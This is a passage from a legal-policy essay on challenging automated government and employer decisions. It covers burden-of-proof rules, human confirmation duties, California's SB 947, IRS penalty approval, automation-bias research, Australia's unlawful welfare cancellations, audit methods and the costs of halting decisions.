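A *split burden* follows the same principle. The person produces what she has or can easily get, the agency produces what it has or can compel others to provide, and the agency loses if doubt remains. If the builder refuses to hand over his bank statements, the reviewer may infer that they would hurt his case. But the reviewer should infer nothing if the mother no longer has a coach ticket from five months ago, because people throw tickets away.

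A drafter can also divide the burden of proof by type of decision. Someone who applies for a benefit should prove her basic facts, since the agency knows nothing about her yet. Once the agency has accepted those facts, it should have to prove that they have changed or that she misled it. Without this division, an agency could ask people to prove their eligibility again whenever a program flagged them.

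Agencies would probably pursue fewer people under this rule, and some who owe money would keep it. The loss may be smaller than one would expect from the number of abandoned cases. Before Robodebt, the Australian department reviewed about 20,000 files a year. The Royal Commission thought these reviews had probably already yielded most of the money, because staff had chosen the largest and likeliest overpayments. The hundreds of thousands of cases that Robodebt added were weaker from the start.

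### When disclosure helps evaders

If an agency reveals how it detects fraud, some people will adapt. A family that plans to emigrate could buy cheap return tickets and leave them unused. Dutch courts have accepted this concern and refused access to the risk models and indicators behind similar systems. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category, so that category's transparency duties do not apply to them.

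An agency can usually keep its selection method secret and still prove its case, because the method picks which files to examine and the evidence in the file should prove the debt. If a tax office picks Mrs Lupin because of a secret score and then discovers an undeclared bank account, she needs to see the account records much more than the score. She might still want the score if she suspects that the office selects people by ethnicity. Overall statistics on whom a system flags can help with that, and De Bellis reports that both Austrian and Dutch authorities could have to release them.

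If the agency relies on the score itself, it should have to either disclose the method or give up that evidence. A Dutch court took a similar approach in 2020 when it ruled on SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud. The state did not disclose the risk model, and the court did not order it to. Without that information, the court could not assess whether the intrusion into people's private lives was justified, so it held that the legislation behind SyRI was invalid.

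Courts can also let a limited group of lawyers and experts examine confidential material, as they do in patent disputes. Sales expects more of this in cases about algorithms but acknowledges it will be slow and expensive. Such a procedure would be out of proportion in a dispute over a benefit of 300 euros a month. An independent body could instead test the system once and publish its error rates for every reviewer to use.

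### When a small firm cannot explain the software

A landlord with three flats may reject tenants because of a score from a screening company. The landlord did not build the system, cannot see how it works and has no one to explain it. If the law makes the landlord prove the score is right, the landlord will lose every dispute.

But the rejected tenant knows even less, and the landlord chose the product. Unlike the tenant, the landlord can also demand evidence from the vendor before signing a contract. A statute could require vendors to give customers a test report with error rates and known weaknesses, and to help them answer challenges. If a test costs 50,000 euros and 500 landlords use the same product, each landlord's share is 100 euros. A landlord who finds that too expensive can call the tenant's previous landlord instead of using the product. Banks have long had a comparable burden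 under Regulation E, which requires them to prove that a customer authorised a disputed transfer, regardless of who wrote their software.

It is harder to decide what the landlord would have to prove. The mother has a legal right to her benefit if she meets the conditions, but nobody has a general right to rent a particular flat. A landlord may prefer another applicant for a poor reason or none. A full burden of proof therefore suits decisions that take away something the person already has, such as closing an account, charging a fee or dismissing a worker. When a company refuses a new customer, it should have to prove that the facts it used about the applicant were correct and, where there are grounds to suspect discrimination, that it did not discriminate.

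### The two-step model of equality law

European equality law already has a rule for those grounds for suspicion. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) explains that a person who alleges indirect discrimination must first show that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately affects a protected group. The organisation then loses, even if it never intended to discriminate, unless it can show that the practice has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means.

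Requiring some initial evidence before the burden shifts is a reasonable compromise between making the person prove everything and letting a bare accusation shift the burden. But people challenging automated decisions often cannot get that evidence. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a bank that rejects a loan application on its website. The applicant sees her own rejection but not whether the bank rejects women more often than men, so she lacks the evidence that would oblige the bank to justify itself.

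The EU's Court of Justice has dealt with a similar difficulty in pay and hiring cases. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid individual supplements under a system that employees could not understand. Women could show only that men in the same pay grades earned 6.85% more on average. The court held that, where a pay system totally lacks transparency and a relatively large number of women earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. Under this approach, an organisation's secrecy can count against it, and a person can challenge an automated decision without seeing the code.

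A drafter can adapt the first step to disputes that don't involve discrimination. The person could meet it by explaining specifically what the system got wrong, identifying a relevant fact it left out, or pointing to a published error rate above a set level. For the mother, "we came home by coach on 3 March, and you have no coach records" would be enough. "I disagree" would not be enough, but it should still halt the decision, because she may need time to find out what information the agency has.

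For decisions that end a benefit or demand repayment, the rule could read:

"When it issues a decision, the agency must disclose the records it relied on. If the person gives a specific reason why the decision is wrong, the agency must prove that the legal conditions for the decision are met. An automated result is never sufficient proof by itself, and the agency may use it as supporting evidence only if it states how often comparable results have been wrong. The agency may not treat a failure to reply as evidence. It may impose a penalty for fraud only with clear and convincing evidence of intent."

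"Clear and convincing" is an American standard of proof between "more likely than not" and the criminal "beyond reasonable doubt". A country without it could use its own criminal standard. Under this clause, the mother would keep her benefit if the coach company had no passenger list and the agency found no other evidence. Some families that had moved abroad would keep theirs too. But the agency could check again a few months later, when local doctor's visits and supermarket payments would show whether a family had come home or still lived abroad.

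## Making human confirmation real and checking that it happens

Making the agency prove its case protects the mother in time only if somebody weighs the proof before her payments stop. Human confirmation is meant to ensure this, but it is easy to fake. An official can click "approve" on 400 flags in a morning without weighing the proof, and the agency can still record all 400 decisions as confirmed.

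### What a confirmation has to contain

A confirmation should come from a named official who can refuse it without getting into trouble. She needs information from outside the system, enough time to consider it, and a duty to record her reasons. In the mother's case, the official would learn nothing new by rereading the airline record, but she might check the payroll records and find that a local employer kept paying the mother after the supposed departure. She could then phone the mother, hear about the coach, and write, "Local wages in March and April. Return by coach plausible. Refused."

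Officials who have the authority to refuse can still find it hard to use. If confirming takes one click while refusing takes a two-page form and a manager's signature, tired people will confirm. Both should take the same amount of work, and the agency should not set targets for the number of benefits stopped.

Outside information matters most when a system infers something it did not observe, such as a move abroad. It matters less for a speeding fine if the photograph clearly shows the number plate, because the official can check the camera's result by eye.

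A statute can require the agency to time careful reviews of a sample of cases and limit each official's daily caseload accordingly, though it can hardly fix how many minutes each review takes. The official's written reasons can be two sentences long, but they should mention a fact about the family in that case, so that officials cannot paste the same paragraph into every file.

A clause could read:

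"A decision based on an automated result has no effect until a named official with authority to refuse confirms it. The official must consider relevant evidence that the system did not produce or use, unless she can verify the result directly, and must record reasons specific to the case. If no official confirms the decision within 30 days after the person's time to reply ends, it lapses. The agency may issue it again only on new evidence."

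### When nobody confirms by the deadline

Suppose a program produces 1,000 flags a week and the staff can properly review 800. Without a deadline, the backlog grows by 200 a week and reaches 10,400 after a year. With a deadline, a decision that nobody has reviewed in time either lapses or takes effect automatically. If 40% of the flags are wrong, about the rate in HMRC's pilot, the 200 unreviewed cases each week contain 80 wrong flags and 120 correct ones.

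| Default | What happens to each week's 200 unreviewed cases | Effect on the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | They wait, and payments continue under the halt | It grows by 200 a week |
| Automatic confirmation | All take effect, and 80 families wrongly lose their benefit | No case waits beyond the deadline |
| Lapse | All end, and 120 ineligible families keep their benefit | No case waits beyond the deadline |

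Lapse and automatic confirmation clear the backlog equally well, but they differ in who understaffing harms. Under automatic confirmation, an agency that halves its reviewing staff saves on wages and stops more benefits. Each week, 600 cases would go unreviewed and 240 families would wrongly lose their money. Under lapse, the same agency would lose 360 correct decisions a week, so it has a reason to hire staff or flag fewer cases.

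The agency can also review the strongest flags first. If 60% of the flags it leaves until last are wrong, only 80 ineligible families keep their benefit each week instead of 120. At 300 euros each, these families cost the agency 24,000 euros a month until it finds new evidence against them. Without the condition about new evidence, the agency could run the program again on the 31st day and restart the time limit.

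If decisions lapse unless an official confirms them by a deadline, the main danger is that officials will approve everything just before it. Automatic confirmation at the deadline avoids that pressure, but only by approving everything without anyone opening the files. Lapse is therefore the better default for benefits and debts, as long as someone checks the quality of the confirmations. For urgent safety orders, such as those against spoiled food, the statute should let a judge or senior official extend the deadline for a stated reason.

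A letter dated 1 March would give the mother until 31 March to reply and the official until 30 April to confirm. If the family really had left, the two months would cost the agency 600 euros.

### California's rule for dismissals

California's Senate Bill 947 requires a human check when employers use software to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the state's labour federation sponsored the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

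The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying "solely" on an automated system for a disciplinary or dismissal decision. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision and must notify the employee. The act does not define "solely" or "primarily".

Suppose a warehouse uses software that scores workers' speed from 0 to 100 and flags everyone below 40. If the software emails the dismissals itself, the employer relies solely on it and breaks the law. If a manager dismisses people because of their scores, the employer relies primarily on the software and has to corroborate its result. If a low score prompts the manager to visit the warehouse, where he finds a worker stealing, the employer can say that it relied on the theft. The hard case is a manager who reads the score, skims the file for two minutes and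 adds a sentence of his own.

The act deals with such cases partly by putting the burden of proof on the employer. If it is established in a proceeding over the human check that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must show either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. An employer that kept no record of the manager's reasoning will struggle to show either. But the employer only has to prove that it followed the procedure, not that the worker was slow.

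This clause also contains a drafting slip. It starts with a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the act refers to discipline and termination. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it dismisses someone. A court would probably reject that argument, since the same sentence later mentions termination, but the legislature should have removed "deactivation" here when it did so elsewhere.

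Corroboration is the act's weakest point. The reviewer may use "other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files, peer reviews and interviews, but may instead use the data that went into the system. Suppose a badge reader runs ten minutes fast and the software counts nine late arrivals. A supervisor who checks the badge log will also count nine, and under the act that corroborates the result. Asking a colleague when the worker usually arrives might have exposed the fault.

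If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. Drafters should copy this rule because it makes the reviewer's doubts binding on the employer. But the act does not set a minimum time for the review or require the reviewer to write down reasons.

The employer must give the worker the notice with the decision, as a separate document in plain language. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the output, and must list a contact person. It does not have to name the reviewer or explain the decision. The worker can ask for a description of her data, but the act sets no deadline for providing it.

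She also has no right to appeal, and her objection does not halt the dismissal. The state's Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief to preserve the status quo during an investigation, which is at most a halt on request. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each unreviewed dismissal counts as one violation, 200 would cost $100,000, which a large company might find cheaper than spending years reviewing everyone it flags.

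### The appeal that California dropped

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, which would have let a worker appeal a decision within 30 days. A reviewer with the power to overturn the decision and no part in making it would have had to examine the evidence and answer in writing within 14 business days. If the worker won, the employer would have had another 21 business days to put things right.

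That adds up to 35 business days, or seven weeks. A dismissed worker who earned $800 a week could lose $5,600 in that time, because the appeal did not suspend the dismissal. The appeal would still have required a second person to answer her objections, which the signed act does not.

The Assembly removed this appeal, along with workers' right to sue, before the governor vetoed the bill (California Senate Rules Committee, *SB 7*, 2025). The table compares the March version with the text that reached the governor (California Legislature, *SB 7*, 2025) and the act he signed a year later.

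| | SB 7, March 2025 | SB 7, as passed in September 2025 | SB 947, as signed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose dismissal it covers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| The reviewer's task | Conduct an investigation and gather supporting information | Review the output and any other relevant information | Corroborate the decision with the system's own data or other information |
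| Appeal to the employer | Yes | No | No |
| Worker's own right to sue under the bill | Yes | No | No |
| Notice before the employer uses a system | Yes | Yes | No |

In his veto message, Newsom objected to requiring notices about even harmless tools and to banning customer ratings as the main input. He also wanted to see how well forthcoming privacy regulations worked first. He shared the concern about automated dismissals and did not object to human review itself. SB 947 therefore left out the advance notice requirement and the ban on ratings.

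Legislators weakened the bill in other ways as it moved through the legislature. California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) shows that in June the bill still required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, a requirement that was later dropped. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed the workers' right to sue and required a description of the worker's data instead of a copy. The act probably doesn't cover drivers and couriers who count as independent contractors, so it would not help a Californian in the position of Uber's French drivers. In one respect the act is stronger than the bill Newsom vetoed, because it shifts the burden of proof to the employer.

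### A supervisor's approval, unless a computer sets the penalty

US tax law has required a form of human confirmation since 1998. When an IRS employee first decides on a penalty, section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code bars the agency from charging it unless the employee's immediate supervisor has personally approved it in writing. The Federal Register quotes a Senate committee's concern that the IRS sometimes imposed penalties without a supervisor's approval. The committee did not want employees to use penalties as bargaining chips.

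The section exempts some routine penalties, such as those for filing late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), a couple did not report some of their 2014 pay. An IRS program found the discrepancy by matching documents and added a penalty that no employee reviewed. Fox Rothschild's *Tax Court Holds That Supervisor Approval Requirement Does Not Apply to Penalties* (2019) reports that the court applied the exemption, so no supervisor had to approve the penalty.

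The exemption fits Congress's purpose, since a program does not bargain. But it is a poor model for automated decisions, because it requires a second person to approve a penalty that an employee has already considered, yet requires no approval when a program proposes one. The amount may be simple arithmetic, but a program that matches documents cannot judge whether the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith, which is a defense to this kind of penalty. The current regulations require approval if the taxpayer disputes the program's notice and an employee works on the case, so someone who never opens the letter gets no human review.

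The requirement has also caused years of litigation because Congress did not specify when the supervisor must approve. Suppose an examiner proposes a $2,000 penalty in March, sends the taxpayer a letter offering an internal appeal in April, and issues the formal notice of deficiency, which allows the taxpayer to petition the Tax Court, in October. Mondaq's *Final Regulations Issued on Penalty Supervisory Approval* explains that the Tax Court generally required approval before the April letter, while several appeals courts accepted it as late as October. Regulations published in the Federal Register (2024) set the later deadline, effective 23 December 2024.

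That choice leaves the examiner six months to use an unapproved penalty as pressure. Latham & Watkins' *Treasury Finalizes Controversial Regulations on IRS Penalty Oversight but Debate Continues* criticises the rules for requiring only a last-minute sign-off. The IRS can fairly reply that an early deadline can cancel a deserved penalty because of a late signature. But the approval is supposed to restrain the examiner while he is still negotiating.

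There was a similar disagreement about form. Tax Notes' *ABA Tax Section Suggests Changes to Proposed Supervisory Approval Regs* reports that the American Bar Association's tax lawyers asked for digital signatures with a time stamp generated by software. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, accepts any writing that the supervisor meant as approval, without a signature or particular words, so an email reading "fine" could be enough. A drafter should require the time-stamped digital signature and name the event that the confirmation must precede, for example "before the agency sends the first letter demanding payment".

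### Whether reviewers correct the machine

Even a well-worded duty to confirm achieves little if reviewers simply agree with the computer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems and blame the staff. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that a particular form of oversight works before relying on it.

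Newer experiments mostly support his doubts. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a chatbot. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of the doctors received advice with errors planted in three cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to rely on training alone.

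In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. Without suggestions, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed it in up to about 90% of cases. In *Thinking, Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people across three experiments and secretly varied whether a chatbot's answers were right. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 25 points when it was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong. Immediate feedback and payment for correct answers improved performance but did not remove the harm from wrong advice.

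In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants who had to correct any error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report errors. This supports making refusal as easy as confirmation.

These participants were not benefits officials, and most of them had nothing to lose if they were wrong. Caseworkers know their field better but have longer queues. But in three Dutch experiments published in 2023, including one with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. So part of the problem may be deference to any recommendation, in which case a colleague's draft decision would need the same scrutiny as a computer's.

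Even careful reviewers can miss rare errors. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people looking for objects in images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. By analogy, an official who has just seen fifty correct flags may be less likely to notice that the fifty-first is wrong.

Human review can still reduce the share of wrong decisions. Suppose 400 of 1,000 flags are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones but also reject 10% of the correct ones. They confirm 200 wrong decisions and 540 right ones, so the share of wrong decisions falls from 40% to 27%. If they caught 90% of the wrong flags instead, it would fall to 7%. Nobody could tell these reviewers apart by reading a statute or a training manual, so somebody has to measure how many wrong flags they catch.

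### Reviewers who use AI themselves

An official with forty files to read will want an AI assistant to summarise them, and SB 947 does not prevent its use. A manager could even corroborate a low score with a performance evaluation that another program generated from the same data.

A second system helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If an AI reviewer independently misses 10% of the 400 wrong flags, 40 remain. If it repeats the first system's mistake on half of them, it misses those 200 and 10% of the rest, so 220 remain. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

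A ban on AI would still be a mistake. A good model may identify the mother's local wages faster than a tired official, and it will check the last file as carefully as the first. Huq's argument for a well-calibrated machine decision has become stronger as models have improved. But a model given only the airline data also lacks the information about the coach, however capable it is. It needs new information, and someone with authority has to be accountable for the result.

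The statute could let the official use AI to find and organise documents, provided she records her own provisional view before seeing any recommendation. The log should show which tool she used and what data it read. If the tool and the original system used the same data, their agreement should not count as outside evidence. The agency should also test the official and the tool together, because a tool that performs well alone can still make its user less careful.

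### How Australia cancelled payments after the law had changed

Australian agencies broke the law for more than two years even though officials took part in the decisions. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in July 2018, penalises job seekers who miss tasks such as appointments and job applications. Someone who repeatedly misses tasks without a valid reason enters a "penalty zone", where the first failure costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third leads to cancellation. The person then waits four weeks and has to apply again.

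The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) makes the framework's policy and Services Australia handles the payments. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official at Services Australia considered whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If there was none, the official recorded the failure in the computer, which immediately cancelled the payment.

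Until 8 April 2022, this matched the law, under which the agency "must" reduce or cancel the payment at that point. An amendment then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response. For example, a person who missed a morning appointment but came in that afternoon might have no good excuse and still not deserve to lose a month's income.

Nobody changed the software or the officials' instructions. DEWR had intended the amendment to support existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" but accepted DEWR's answer that no process would change.

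As a result, 964 people unlawfully lost their payments in 985 decisions. A human was involved in every case, but only to answer the question about the excuse, and nobody asked whether to cancel the payment. An auditor who checked each file only for an official's name would have found one.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The law gives officials a choice about cancellation |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers warn DEWR about the automated cancellations |
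| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations for persistent failures, under section 42AF(2) |
| 24 September 2024 | DEWR pauses cancellations for failing to reconnect in time, under section 42AM |
| March 2025 | DEWR pauses further cancellations and the reductions of one or two weeks |

DEWR took almost ten months after the first warning to stop the cancellations. If the 985 decisions were spread evenly over the period, about 350 came after the warning and roughly 130 after the draft advice. The Ombudsman criticised DEWR for leaving job seekers to bear the risk while it decided what to do. A statute could limit this delay, for example by requiring an agency to suspend a type of automated decision within 14 days of written advice that such decisions are probably unlawful.

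The Ombudsman also reports that another 45 people wrongly received automated cancellations after the decision to pause. These fell under section 42AM, which covers people who do not get back in touch within four weeks of being told to. That section has nothing to do with the missing discretion. DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a 'reconnection requirement' within 4 weeks* attributes the September pause to a computer fault dating from December 2020. The system counted the four weeks from the wrong notice, so people had two fewer days to get back in touch.

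The Ombudsman gives no dates for the 45 cancellations, so it is unclear which pause they followed. If they came between July and September, the July pause was too narrow, since it stopped cancellations under one section while faulty ones continued under another. If they came after 24 September, the software kept cancelling payments despite an order that covered them. A drafter should guard against both failures by making a halt apply to every provision under which the system can stop a payment and requiring proof that the halt has taken effect.

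The 45 may also be a small part of the problem with section 42AM. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) cites a Guardian report that the authorities illegally cancelled the payments of more than 300,000 people.

Compensation was also slow. By 1 December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received it, averaging about $1,445 each, or roughly four weeks of payments. The Ombudsman found DEWR's approach unfair because people seeking more had to find old records to prove the effects of the agency's own mistake. Almost half of the 964 were First Nations people, who made up 16% of those using the employment service.

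The same report criticised automatic suspensions in the penalty zone, which stop the money before the person can explain, and recommended allowing five days before a suspension. It also found that letters about penalties did not explain the decisions properly. DEWR promised in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* not to resume reductions and cancellations until it could clearly demonstrate that they were lawful. Its secretary later told a Senate committee that this would take an extended period, according to AAP's *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*.

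### What an auditor should check

Both Australian agencies had quality checks, but none of them found the error. Services Australia looked for decisions that legislation did not support, but it assumed that the automatic cancellation was lawful. DEWR tested whether its software followed its own business rules. The Ombudsman's guidance recommends basing the tests on the legislation itself and repeating them whenever the system changes. An auditor should also repeat them whenever the law changes, because the software stayed the same when the law changed in 2022.

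The **decision log** should record when the system raised the flag, who opened the file, what they looked at, which questions they answered, and when enforcement began. The auditor can then list each decision that the statute requires and look for a matching entry. In the Australian case, the log would have contained an answer about the excuse and an immediate cancellation, but nothing about whether to cancel. The system should record the times automatically so that nobody can add a confirmation afterwards.

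**Time per review** can expose reviews that cannot have happened. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna defended the process as a quick check of routine claims after treatment, but nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence that a review was real, because an official can leave a file open while doing something else. If the agency sets a minimum of five minutes, many reviews will last exactly that long. It is better to look at the whole distribution of review times and examine the fastest tenth of the cases.

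**Overturn rates** are more informative next to the refusal rate, the share of flags that officials refuse to confirm.

| | Reviewers overturn few challenged decisions | Reviewers overturn many challenged decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Officials refuse few flags | The system may be accurate, or people with good cases may not challenge | Officials are probably approving flags without checking them |
| Officials refuse many flags | Officials catch the errors, but the system produces too many | The system is poor, and officials miss many of its errors |

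Australia's framework had such a warning. The Ombudsman found that Services Australia and DEWR overturned a high share of decisions made by the private employment services that supervise job seekers, and that DEWR's action against those services did not reflect this. Overturn rates cover only challenged decisions, so the auditor should also have independent staff re-examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions, including by phoning the people concerned.

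**Seeded errors** directly measure how many mistakes officials catch. The auditor puts files with a known error into the ordinary queue and counts how many the officials refuse. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The files should resemble decisions that reviewers have overturned, and the system must block any enforcement on them. Using more files gives a more precise estimate. If officials catch 8 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%, but if they catch 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%.

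Officials may see seeded errors as a trap, so an agency should use the results to change caseloads and software before it uses them to discipline anyone. Seeding may also keep reviewers more alert to real errors, since people miss errors more often when errors are rare.

**Proving that the software obeys the halt** takes two tests. In a copy of the system, the auditor creates a fictitious claimant, enters a challenge, and tries every step the halt forbids, and each attempt should fail. In the live system, a daily search should find no enforcement steps on any file that has a halt or lacks a confirmation. After each pause in 2024, a search for new cancellations under any section would have found the 45 cases within a day.

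The results should have consequences. An auditor who finds even one forbidden step should be able to suspend that type of enforcement until the agency finds the cause and restores the money. To address weak reviews, the statute could set a minimum share of seeded errors that officials must catch, such as 80%. If they fall below it, the agency would have to re-examine the decisions they confirmed since the last test and keep paying the people affected until it finishes.

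## Estimating and containing the administrative cost

Reviewers' time costs money, and payments that continue during a review sometimes go to people who have no right to them. A finance ministry will want both figures before it accepts a halt. A drafter can estimate them with a short sum:

reviews = adverse decisions × challenge rate × hours per review × hourly cost

delay = failed challenges × monthly sum at stake × months of waiting × share never recovered

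net cost = reviews + delay − value of the errors avoided

### What a halt costs in a year

A hypothetical agency issues 100,000 adverse decisions a year and keeps them in force when people challenge them. If 5% of people challenge and each review takes two hours at £40 an hour, the 5,000 reviews cost £400,000. If halting decisions on challenge raised the challenge rate to 20%, the agency would have to carry out 20,000 reviews, which would cost £1.6 million and need about 27 staff, each working 1,500 hours a year.

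Delay costs the agency money only when a challenge fails, since a person who wins was entitled to the payments anyway. If 60% of challenges (12,000) fail, each involves £150 a month, and the agency never recovers 30% of its overpayments, a one-month wait costs 12,000 × £150 × 0.3, or £540,000. A six-month wait costs £3.24 million.

| | Challenges | Staff | Reviews | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
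| No halt | 5,000 | 7 | £400,000 | None for the agency | £400,000 |
| Halt, one-month wait | 20,000 | 27 | £1.6 million | £540,000 | £2.14 million |
| Halt, six-month wait | 20,000 | 27 | £1.6 million | £3.24 million | £4.84 million |

Introducing the halt with a one-month wait adds £1.74 million a year. Letting the wait grow to six months adds another £2.7 million, so the speed of review affects the cost more than the halt itself.

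Shortening the queue is mostly a one-off expense. To cut the wait from six months to one, the agency has to clear five months of challenges, or about 8,300 reviews. This would cost about £670,000 at the usual hourly rate, and the agency would then save £2.7 million every year as long as it keeps up with new cases. It should hire before the halt takes effect, because the seven reviewers who coped before could handle only about a quarter of the new challenges and would be almost 15,000 cases behind after a year.

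The value of the errors avoided is harder to estimate. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 challenges succeeded before the halt was introduced, and 8,000 of the 20,000 succeed afterwards. The agency then corrects 5,000 more wrong decisions a year. With a one-month wait, each extra correction costs £348, less than two and a half months of the disputed payment. The 3,000 people who would have won anyway also get their money on time.

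The law already entitled those 5,000 people to the payments they keep receiving because of the halt, and the agency was saving that money only by mistake. A finance ministry might still count the payments as a cost of the halt. At £150 a month each, they come to £9 million over a year, far more than the cost of the reviews.

### Challenge and overturn rates in practice

The challenge rate is the least certain number in the sum, and real systems differ widely.

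| System | Adverse decisions | Share challenged | Share of challenges that succeed, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| German tax offices, 2024 | No count available | Unknown (5.9 million objections) | 68% of those settled |
| YouTube Content ID, 2025 | 2.5 billion | 0.51% | 67% |
| Invented agency with a halt | 100,000 | 20% | 40% |

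Medicare Advantage plans require patients to get the insurer's approval before some treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by an American health policy organisation, gives the figures in the table. Insurers vary so much that a national average is a poor forecast for any one organisation. People appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser and 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser overturned 51% of appealed refusals, while Centene overturned 95.5%.

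German tax offices settled almost 4.1 million objections and granted 68% of them, according to Dieckert's *Ihre Mandanteninformationen* (2025), a newsletter that summarises the finance ministry's statistics. Lohnsteuerhilfe Bayern's *Fehler in der Steuererklärung gemacht?*, a press release from a tax-help association, reports 5.9 million objections in 2024 and 2.8 million changed tax notices, which suggest a success rate of 47%. The two sources agree on the number of successes, since 68% of 4.1 million is about 2.8 million. The 47% rate is lower because it divides those successes by all the new objections, which outnumbered the settled ones by 1.8 million.

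New objections in Germany fell by 40.4% in 2024, after a year in which many owners had contested new property tax valuations. An office that budgeted for 2024 from 2023 figures would have expected about two-thirds more objections than it got, so a drafter should check several years of figures before choosing a challenge rate.

Queues can also last long after a surge. In September 2026, ntv's *Gegen 335.340 Einkommensteuerbescheide laufen Einsprüche* (2026) reported pending objections to 335,340 income tax notices in Bavaria alone. That is almost 17 times as many as the challenges the invented agency receives in a year with a halt. At two hours each, the Bavarian cases would occupy about 447 people for a year.

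Content ID is YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploaded videos. Rights holders choose in advance whether a match should block the video, track it or redirect its advertising money. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that uploaders disputed 12.8 million of these claims, or about 0.5%, but challenged 9.9% of the removals that rights holders requested through a web form. A likely reason is that uploaders have more to lose from a removal, which takes the whole video down, whereas more than 90% of Content ID claims only redirect the video's advertising money. The 20% in the example may therefore be realistic for a benefit people live on, even though it is well above the average in either system.

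### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

People appealed 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals, and insurers overturned 80.7% of those, or 9.3% of all refusals. The published figures don't show how many unappealed refusals were wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all of them were right, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong and only the 2.2% of refusals upheld on appeal were right.

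People with strong evidence have more reason to appeal, so the success rate of appeals may overstate how often refusals are wrong. In KFF's 2022 figures for the government-run version of Medicare, 63.9% of appeals about medical equipment succeeded, compared with 26.3% of appeals about ambulance transport, which makes the equipment decisions look much worse. But people appealed only 1.5% of equipment refusals and 19.6% of ambulance refusals, so successful appeals affected about 1% of all equipment refusals and 5% of all ambulance refusals. Appeal rates can't be used to correct for this reliably, because a low appeal rate doesn't always come with a high success rate. For certain hospital services, people appealed only 6.6% of refusals and won 22.2% of those appeals.

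A challenge can also succeed against a decision that was reasonable when the agency made it. KFF notes that some insurers may have reversed a refusal because the original request lacked documents. Similarly, the German finance ministry's *Statistik über die Einspruchsbearbeitung in den Finanzämtern im Jahr 2021* (2022) reports that many people file their tax return or claim an expense only after they object. Others object because of a pending test case, and the tax office satisfies them by marking the notice as provisional. The ministry also had no count of the decisions its offices issued, so nobody could calculate a challenge rate.

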